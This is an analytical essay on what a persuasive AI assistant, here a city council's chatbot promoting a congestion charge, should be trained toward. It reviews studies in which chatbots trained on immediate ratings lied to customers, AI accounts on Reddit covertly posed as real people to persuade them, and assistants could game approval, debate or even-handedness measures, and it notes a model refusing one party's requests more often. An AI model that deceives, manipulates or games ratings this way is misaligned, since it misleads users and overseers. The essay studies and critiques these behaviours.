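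*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why immediate ratings reward false optimism. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A person who rates it straight away has to guess what will happen, and that guess is influenced by what the adviser said. An adviser can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the person expect more from the same advice.

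In simplified form, let *U(s)* be how well things turn out for the person if the facts are *s*. The person's foresight value is

Σ b(s) × U(s),

where *b(s)* is the probability that he or she gives to *s* after the conversation. The hindsight value is

Σ P(s) × U(s),

where *P(s)* comes from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, and buying one without it is worth −1. If the assistant makes her 90% sure that a set has 8K, her foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model's probability is 5%, the hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The world model may also be wrong, but what the assistant tells the customer doesn't affect the model's errors, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

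Hindsight simulation is one way to do this. The customer decides what to buy, software simulates the result, and the customer or a stand-in then gives the rating used to train the assistant.

In the main test, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about the features. Language models played the customers and supplied the ratings. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

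When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction kept rising while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, no television had 8K, but the chatbot said that two did. When customers instead rated the chatbot after learning whether the product met their requirement, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the sets had 8K. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

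The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
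| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The differences may be larger or smaller in ordinary shopping, since the researchers assigned the requirements and participants chose from a short menu of questions.

An assistant could also exploit a gap in the method. People who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant falsely told a customer that no set met her needs, she could leave satisfied and never find out.

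Hindsight is harder to simulate for a congestion charge. The council would have to describe the city a year later, and its account of quiet streets and punctual buses would be another argument for the charge. Even an accurate simulation would not show a resident how the assistant had influenced her. A chatbot that bullied customers into buying a television that suited them could still get high hindsight ratings.

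### Telling people that a chatbot steered them

An experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to informed approval. In it, 2,012 people who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive. Software had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

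Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, a change that could be due to chance. Only 30% to 39% had kept their book at first, so a drop of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them gave it up.

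Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. Standing by a book doesn't show approval of the chatbot that promoted it, because someone can find a sales pitch disgraceful and still want the novel. Advance warning didn't make the later explanation redundant. One group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw labels on them, yet its keep rate also fell by 5 points after the full explanation.

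### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

The best-known case of people crediting an AI's arguments and learning later that an AI wrote them comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a delta (∆) to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there.

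*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how language models drafted 16 replies to a post, a model acting as judge chose among them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. These personalized replies earned deltas 18% of the time and replies based on the post alone 17%, compared with 3% for people's replies. The AI figures leave out more than half of the posts, because those posts later disappeared from the forum.

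The posters who awarded those deltas probably thought they were crediting a person. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience to gain authority.

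The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators announced it to the forum on April 26. Their announcement, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, objected to the undisclosed AI, the profiling and the lack of consent. The moderators had also filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to discourage publication. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment, as did academics elsewhere, and the announcement drew about 1,500 comments. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks minimal. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the researchers decided not to publish.

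None of this shows what the persuaded users thought. No one seems to have systematically asked the users who awarded deltas whether they stood by their change of mind or found the methods acceptable. Some may have joined the protest, and others may never have heard about it.

The researchers could have asked the persuaded users whether they approved, because deltas are public and show who awarded them. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), which is about a different Reddit experiment, rejects informing participants by private message because users see too much content to remember one interaction. That is plausible for that experiment, in which accounts gave users awards, but less plausible for an argument that a user had publicly credited with changing their mind.

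The case shows why credit from people who don't know how they were influenced can't substitute for informed approval. The critics had many reasons to object besides optimized persuasion, so the case doesn't show that people object to it as such. A council assistant that introduced itself as a machine working for the council would avoid several of those other objections.

### Influence that produces its own approval

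Even if the council told its residents everything and most of them approved, they would be judging the influence with minds it had changed. A sufficiently good persuader could make people content with whatever it had done to them.

Philosophers met this problem in debates about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that subsequent consent could justify paternalism, but she had to exclude consent produced by the interference itself, as in brainwashing. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examined adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People may therefore be content because they stopped wanting what they couldn't have, rather than because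 they got what they wanted.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced a similar difficulty with nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They said nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 article, Sunstein acknowledged that this standard doesn't give a single answer when the nudge shapes people's later judgment. If automatic enrolment leaves employees happy with their pensions, and not enrolling them leaves them happy with their larger take-home pay, both policies meet the standard.

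*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through the problem for AI. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want to see them now, but as a believer he would always want to see them. Each one is worth −100 by his present standards and +100 by a believer's, so three score −300 or +300 depending on which standards are used. A system that aims to satisfy Bob's final standards will convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that such a target gives the system free rein to influence people, and that ordinary training on people's ratings resembles it, because people rate the model after it has had a chance to influence them.

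### Ways to discount manufactured approval

One remedy is to ask people whether they approve before the influence begins. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one. It also gives the system no credit for helping people learn. A patient who begins therapy with unhealthy habits of thought might prefer a therapist who encourages those habits.

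The council could make better use of the earlier self by asking about methods instead of conclusions. Before the conversation, the care worker could say whether she would let the assistant use her job to choose its examples, or pick its replies by predicting which will move her most. A conversation about traffic will probably change her views on traffic more than her views on these methods. But she may be too strict in advance. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested this kind of reaction and found that people in the United States and Britain rated political outreach as less acceptable, and more threatening to their freedom, when it aimed to persuade.

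Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person, before or after any possible influence, would rate the result at least as highly as no influence. This blocks manufactured approval, because the original Bob has a veto, but it also blocks most other influence. A person who firmly believes a false conspiracy theory might veto the conversation that would have corrected it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

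Asking later gives politeness and enthusiasm time to wear off. It also helps if the new attitude fades, because the resident then judges the conversation with views closer to her earlier ones. Waiting does little if the attitude lasts, since a converted Bob will approve just as warmly next year. An ordinary resident may also have forgotten too much of the conversation by then to judge it.

Full disclosure removes approval that depended on ignorance, but someone who now cares deeply about the charge may excuse almost any method that persuaded her. The council can check for this by asking her whether the same methods would be acceptable in an assistant run by the charge's opponents. If she would accept them only from supporters of the charge, she is probably judging the conclusion rather than the methods.

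Independent advice comes from someone the assistant hasn't influenced. English law has a similar safeguard for people who guarantee a spouse's business debts, and banks usually insist that they see a solicitor first. The care worker could discuss the disclosure with a person or organisation she chooses before she answers. But her adviser may also be persuasive, and replacing the assistant's influence with an opponent's would not make her judgment more independent.

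The council can also estimate how much approval the assistant produced by randomly assigning residents to talk with it about either the charge or gardening, then showing both groups the same account of its methods for promoting the charge. If 75% of the first group find the methods acceptable and 50% of the second do, the conversation about the charge raised approval by 25 points. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because people who have experienced the methods may know they are milder than they sound. Still, the council shouldn't present the 75% as an impartial verdict.

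### A procedure for the disclosure and the question

The council could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Before the conversation, record the resident's view of the charge and which methods of influence she would accept.
2. About a week afterwards, ask her what she thinks changed her mind. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes interviews that revealed a chatbot's strategies in stages, so that researchers could record people's own accounts before the disclosure altered them.
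3. Give her the conversation and a short disclosure that someone outside the project has written.
4. Check that she has understood it, and explain again if she hasn't. In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, only 79% of the people who received a disclosure of persuasive intent recalled it correctly.
5. Let her take a few days and consult anyone she likes.
6. Ask separately whether she still supports the charge, whether she is glad the conversation happened, and whether this was an acceptable way to influence her.
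7. If she objects, let her withdraw anything she did as a result, such as signing a petition.

The disclosure has to be specific. For the care worker, it might read: "The council trained this assistant to increase support for the charge. At each turn, it drafted 12 replies and sent the one that a computer model predicted would increase your support most. It used the story about the nurse after you mentioned your job. It did not tell you that traffic had returned in two of the five cities it described."

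The facts in the disclosure should come from training records and logs, because the assistant's own explanation may be wrong. Even then, nobody may know why training favoured a particular phrase. The disclosure should cover the purpose and typical effect as well as the tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, in many cases while it followed a hidden incentive. Scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved, so a list of tactics would not have told participants how much the chatbot had influenced them.

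A system can game even this procedure. An assistant rewarded for approval may learn to flatter residents, or to justify its methods in advance by telling them how much it cares about the city. It could also win approval by hardly influencing anyone, since people have little to object to when hardly anything has happened to them. Approval therefore works better as a requirement for persuasion than as the system's only objective.

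### People who don't answer

Suppose the assistant persuades 1,000 residents and the council sends all of them the disclosure and the question. 400 reply, and 320 of them approve. The council could truthfully announce that 80% of those who replied approved.

It knows nothing about the other 600. If all of them disapprove, approval among the persuaded is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. If all of them approve, it is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. The usual margin of error for 400 replies, about 4 points either way, doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that the people who replied are a random sample. In general, if a share *r* of people reply and a share *a* of those approve, overall approval lies between

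r × a and r × a + (1 − r).

The width of that range is the share of people who didn't reply, so the council would need a 90% response rate to narrow it to 10 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the council can't safely assume where the true figure lies between them. Angry people may be especially keen to answer, or they may want nothing more to do with the council.

A small follow-up is more useful than another round of reminders. The council could telephone a random 60 of the 600 nonrespondents and pay them for their time. If 54 answer and 27 of those approve, approval among the 60 is between 45% and 55%, depending on the six who didn't answer. Applying that range to all 600 puts overall approval between 59% and 65%, with a standard error of about 4 points because the follow-up sample is small. This estimate is well below the original 80% and much narrower than the range of 32% to 92%.

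If the answers are used in training, ignoring people who don't reply has the same flaw as ignoring those who skip a test of understanding. Counting a missing reply as disapproval avoids this flaw, but then the assistant benefits from coaxing people to reply. The council should therefore send the survey itself and prevent the assistant from mentioning it.

### Developers' published rules

Some developers ask their models to consider in advance whether people would object. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

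OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions forbade the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. That wording doesn't clearly cover an assistant that pursues a council's agenda. When OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, it included honesty and transparency, and human agency, among five central values, but someone still has to judge whether a particular attempt at persuasion respects them.

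Anthropic's rule resembles informed after-the-fact approval, except that the model has to imagine the disclosure. Claude can therefore apply the rule to every message before sending it, without surveying anyone. But the rule relies on what Claude is comfortable with, and training for persuasion could change that. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became worse at recognizing their own fabrications as training went on. The council could test its assistant's judgment by having it predict which residents would object after a full disclosure, then comparing those predictions with what the residents say.

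## Choosing a target when the question turns on values

The question of whether it is fair to charge a care worker the same as a well-paid lawyer may have no answer, unlike the question of whether traffic will fall. Even if it does, the council has no agreed way to find it. But an argument about fairness is rarely about values alone, and a care worker who calls the charge unfair may be relying on several kinds of claim.

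| Kind of question | Example | Target that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What do people who drive into the centre earn? | Belief accuracy |
| Predictive | Will earlier buses be running within a year? | Calibration |
| Conceptual | Does "fair" mean the same price for everyone, or the same share of pay? | Understanding |
| Evaluative | Should cleaner air come before the cost to people on early shifts? | None of these three |

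Informed approval and resistance to counterargument can apply to any of the four, because neither requires a known correct answer. But they don't show whether the assistant dealt fairly with the values at stake.

The conceptual part, which is what "fair" means, is easy to overlook. Suppose the charge is £6 a day, the care worker earns £100 a day and the lawyer earns £600. They pay the same price, but it takes 6% of her pay and 1% of the lawyer's. If fairness means paying for the congestion you cause, she may have a different complaint, since she drives in before the roads are busy. The assistant can explain these meanings of fairness and test whether she could apply each of them to a new proposal, such as a discount for low earners, but the test can't determine which meaning should count.

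Separating the parts can also show that a disagreement is less about values than it seemed. She may object because she believes most drivers in the centre are low-paid. If records show otherwise, learning this might change her mind without changing what she cares about.

But sorting the claims can also be a way to persuade people. Calling the charge "the efficient option" presents a judgment as a measurement, and whoever sorts the claims decides which ones are treated as having a correct answer. The council could ask supporters and opponents what evidence would change their answer to each question. If neither side can think of any, the question is probably about values.

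### When only part of the question earns a reward

Suppose the council rewards the assistant for accurate and well-calibrated beliefs about traffic but does not score fairness. If a message about traffic earns 0.05 on average and a message about fairness earns nothing, training will teach the assistant to fill the conversation with messages about traffic.

This can change the care worker's opinion without changing any of her beliefs. Say she gives the charge 80 out of 100 for its effect on traffic and 20 for fairness. If she weighs the two equally, her overall rating is 50. After twelve messages about traffic, she might give traffic a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3, which raises her rating to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. The assistant has gained the council 12 points, and a test of accuracy can't detect this because the messages were true.

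In experiments in the 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder found that people who watched more television news about an issue, such as defence, gave it more weight when they judged the president, an effect political scientists call priming.

The council could let residents choose the topics and stop rewarding the AI for traffic facts after the first few. It could also ask residents before and after the conversation how much each consideration matters to them. Their answers may change for good reason, as when someone learns that traffic matters more to her than she had realized. But if nearly everyone comes to give more weight to the topics that earn a reward, the council should suspect that the reward is causing the shift.

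### Could there be a moral answer key?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, "the charge is unfair" may be true or false, and belief accuracy would apply to it in principle. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism.

However, realism doesn't settle which moral answers are right. The same philosophers split roughly evenly between three families of moral theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties, or by the character they express. A council that wanted an answer key would have to pick a theory and then get people to agree on what it implies for bus routes and early shifts. Almost everybody accepts some moral claims, such as that the council shouldn't charge people more because of their ethnicity, but residents don't need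 an assistant's help with those.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a proper scoring rule needs an outcome. If the assistant says there is a 60% chance that the charge is unfair, there will never be an outcome to score that forecast against.

Even if the anti-realists are right, people can reason badly about values by contradicting themselves or relying on false assumptions. The candidate targets below measure how people reason, or how the assistant treats those who disagree, so a designer can use them without first settling the metaethics.

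### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which a person has to state an opposing view so well that its holders can't tell the statement from one of their own. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

After talking with the assistant, the care worker would write the best case for the charge, without help. Supporters would read it among cases written by real supporters and guess which were genuine. If they accept 80% of the genuine cases and 60% of those by opponents who used the assistant, the opponents' acceptance rate is three quarters of the genuine one. Supporters of the charge would take the same test in reverse. Unlike a test of mechanisms, this test can reveal that a resident has heard only one side's reasons, because that resident will struggle to write the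 other side's case.

The obvious way for the assistant to game this test is to teach residents a few familiar slogans. Real supporters often argue badly, so slogans may pass as genuine more easily than a thoughtful case. Asking supporters whether the statement gives their reasons the way they would want, instead of whether it is genuine, reduces the incentive to teach slogans. The assistant could still teach the opposing case accurately and then spend the rest of the conversation attacking it.

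Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test as one of its aims for the model, meaning the model should describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. An assistant could pass this test and still leave a resident unable to explain why her neighbour disagrees with her, so the training target for a persuasive AI has to test the resident instead of the AI.

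### Reasons that match conclusions

Another approach is to check whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. The political scientist Simon Niemeyer and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure this in groups. Each resident would rate a list of considerations, such as "people on early shifts have no alternative to driving", and rank a set of policies, such as the charge, a charge with discounts, and more buses. For every pair of residents, an analyst then calculates

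gap = |similarity of their ratings − similarity of their rankings|,

where each similarity is a correlation between −1 and 1. The index equals 1 when the average gap is zero, and it falls as the gap grows.

The reasoning is that two people's policy preferences should differ about as much as their reasons do. If two residents rate the considerations alike but rank the policies in opposite orders, something outside the list is influencing at least one of the rankings. It could be party loyalty, a misunderstanding of what the policies do, or a good reason that the list left out. In 19 citizens' forums, Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index nearly always rose as people deliberated.

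Rewarding the assistant for narrowing this gap has a serious flaw, because it can earn the reward by getting people to fit their reasons to their conclusions. Suppose the care worker's and a bus driver's ratings of the considerations have a similarity of 0.7, and their rankings of the policies have a similarity of −0.1, a gap of 0.8. The assistant could explain what each policy would do, which might raise the similarity of their rankings to 0.6 and reduce the gap to 0.1. Or it could talk the care worker out of the considerations that don't suit her ranking, which might lower the similarity of their ratings to −0.2. The gap would again be 0.1, so the assistant would earn the same reward.

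Propaganda that gives everyone the same reasons and the same ranking would score a perfect 1. The council could compare residents' final rankings with the considerations they held before the conversation, so that the assistant couldn't raise its score by changing those considerations. But this would also penalize the assistant when a resident learns something that ought to change what she considers important.

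### Change that comes from balanced information

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a way to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organizers poll a random sample, give its members briefing materials that advocates on different sides have vetted, and bring them together. The participants talk in small groups with moderators and question competing experts. The organizers then poll them again, along with a control group that didn't take part.

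Fishkin's final poll is informative because the process before it was balanced, and he isn't trying to move opinion in any direction. This makes the poll difficult to turn into a training target, because a reward for opinion change after balanced information is still a reward for opinion change.

The council might instead run a deliberative poll and reward the assistant for bringing other residents closer to the result. Suppose average support in the sample rises from 40 to 52. If 52 becomes the target, the assistant earns its reward by raising the care worker's support from 35 to 52, even if her objection is sound. This still rewards attitude change, but toward a target set by a better-informed group. The average may also hide a group that became more firmly opposed for reasons she shares.

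A deliberative poll is more useful as a check on the assistant. The council could randomly assign some residents to the poll and others to the assistant, then compare how their opinions change. If the deliberators split but nearly all the assistant's users move towards supporting the charge, the assistant is probably doing something other than informing them. The comparison depends on the quality of the briefing materials, which may leave out people whom advocates on both sides overlook.

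### Statements that opponents will endorse

An AI system can try to write something that people who disagree will all accept, instead of changing individuals' minds. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained one of the first such systems at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

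Groups of about five people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. A language model trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly then drafted 16 group statements. A smaller model predicted how each person would rank them, and software combined these predictions in a simulated election in which everyone's vote counted equally. The group ranked the winners of several such elections, and members wrote criticisms of the group's favourite. The system used the criticisms to write revised versions, which the group then ranked.

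The predictor learned from people's real rankings of statements, so it estimated approval much as Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor estimated attitude change.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and were promised a generous bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time, a modest margin. The machine wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

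Participants preferred the revised statement, which used their criticisms, to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions made without them, so they weren't only favoring the latest version.

Tessler and colleagues didn't train their system to change minds, but people who used it did change their views. Group agreement, measured as the share of members on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the proportion reaching unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the system's, so the cause may be mediation in general.

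The initial majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revisions, so the difference wasn't because the statements ignored dissenters.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no clear link between how far the statements leaned toward one side and how far groups moved toward it. This is some reassurance about bias, but the analysis was exploratory and can't rule out influence through the wording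 or choice of arguments.

#### Weaknesses of joint approval

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believes that a charge halved traffic in the next city, the group statement may repeat it and everyone may approve. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the system within a larger process. Their online assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that such assemblies normally include.

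Vague statements also win approval most easily. "Any charge should be fair to residents and good for the city" would offend nobody, but it wouldn't settle anything. The outside raters' comments on clarity suggest that the machine's statements weren't empty, but those statements came from a system that had picked the best of 16 drafts. Heavier training on approval could make statements blander, so a designer should also test whether readers can tell what a statement would permit or forbid.

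The way the council combines people's approval matters as much as the approval itself. Suppose 80 supporters and 20 opponents of the charge rate two statements:

| | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Overall approval | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 30% |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Rewarding overall approval selects A, which most opponents reject. Rewarding the lower of the two figures selects B, but that rule gives a small group a veto, so the council has to decide which groups get one.

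Agreement may not be worth having either, because if one side is badly wrong about what it owes the other, a compromise between them is partly wrong too. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

Another criticism comes from *Computation and Deliberation* in Communications of the ACM, which argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Members of a Habermas Machine group write to a computer and never talk to each other, so they may finish with a statement they like but no better relationship with the people who disagreed.

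A version of this target has since reached a large public. In 2025 the social network X began letting AI systems draft Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which Bakker co-wrote, proposes training the AI writers on such ratings. Notes mostly correct facts, though, so success there wouldn't show that the method suits arguments about fairness. Evidence on deliberation is still thin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports many demonstrations of language models mediating deliberation but relatively few tests of how well they work.

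### AI debates about subjective questions

Debate between AI systems can help a judge find the truth when there is one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models 300 questions, each several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs.

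Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's answer, such as a vindictive judge for a model that had put duty before revenge. They let the model choose which side to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. For a council assistant that knows a resident's values, the easiest position to argue may likewise be the one she already leans towards.

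The judge in the debates was another language model, instructed to be objective. Debaters won more often when they defended their own prior answers. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with most of the debaters' own answers, as a model with similar training might.

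The results also depended on the format and the measure of success. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously in their 2026 debates. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's prior answer, it rated those that didn't match as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding wins would therefore have favoured different speeches from rewarding argument quality.

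These debates are a good reason not to treat winning a debate about fairness as evidence of the better case, though no people judged them, so they aren't direct evidence of how residents would react. When a question is factual, a designer can discover that the judge prefers the second speaker by checking the verdicts against the answers, but a question of values has no answers to check. Unless someone thought to vary the speaking order, the AI would be trained on the judge's bias.

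### Equal help for both sides

A designer can also ignore what residents conclude and require the assistant to help each side equally well. AI developers already test their general-purpose models for this.

In its 2025 test, Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 mainly American political topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposite sides, for example one for a persuasive essay in favour of each party's health policy. A language model judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

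The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. It agreed with GPT-5's verdicts 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But models can agree and still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user asked.

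OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, which uses about 500 questions to cover 100 topics from five political angles each. A model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged questions from the left produced the most.

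More recent scores are close to the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a news site that AI largely runs, reports that Anthropic gave its three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99% in October 2026. The site found no count of pairs or margin of error for that score. In its own small test, two outside models judged that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed between 34 and 36 of the 36 pairs. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, repeating a request exposed more bias, which a test that asks only once could easily miss. The model declined to write a Republican's email to neighbours in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

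Other measures give quite different impressions:

- Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five models mostly landed near the middle of the country's politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI of four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

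These results are consistent with the high scores, because a model can give both sides answers that are equally well written and equally inaccurate. The middle isn't neutral either, since a compromise on the congestion charge is itself a position, and where the middle lies depends on which parties a country has.

A more basic limit of equal help, for a council, is that it doesn't ensure each person hears about the other side. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore score about 95% for even-handedness while most of its answers leave opposing views out. That is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay. But the care worker sees only the answers to her own questions, so it does her little good that an opponent could have got an equally good essay.

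The test also uses single requests, whereas the council's assistant holds conversations and can choose what to raise. The council could simulate pairs of residents with opposite views, have them ask matching questions over a whole conversation, and compare what the assistant volunteers to each. It shouldn't require the arguments for both sides to be equally persuasive, because if one side has the better case, the assistant could meet that requirement only by arguing that side badly.

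### Having no persuasive target

The simplest policy is to give the assistant no persuasive target on questions of value. It would answer factual questions and explain what people disagree about, but get no reward for which view a resident adopts. There is a strong case for this policy. If an assistant rewarded for accuracy misleads people about traffic, a later traffic count can expose the error, but no count can expose a mistake about fairness. One assistant may also talk with every resident, so a slight bias in its reward would push the whole city in the same direction.

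Anthropic has trained Claude along these lines since early 2024. It rewards, among other traits, the view that it isn't Claude's place to try to influence people on controversial political subjects. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow this standard, so a council could choose a different one.

People don't seem to miss the persuasion much. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for were about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week some time before the election. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to want help deciding on lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A congestion charge is closer to a ballot measure than to a presidential race, so residents may well ask the assistant what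 it thinks they should do.

The main objection is that informing people also involves choices. The assistant has to leave most things out, choose what to mention first, and decide whether to call the payment a charge, a fee or a tax. OpenAI acknowledges that bias can come through emphasis and selective evidence even when every fact is correct. In OpenAI's test, even the model answers written to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score. An assistant with no persuasive target is also still trained toward something, and if training rewards it for pleasing users, it will learn whatever emphasis pleases them.

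This objection means the council has to check the assistant's emphasis even when nobody intends to persuade, but it doesn't justify rewarding the assistant for changing people's values. Supporters and opponents could agree on the considerations that any conversation about fairness should offer, and the council could then randomly vary which ones come first. If residents who hear about traffic first end up 6 points more favourable than those who hear about early shifts first, the order alone accounts for the difference, and the council shouldn't leave the order to training.

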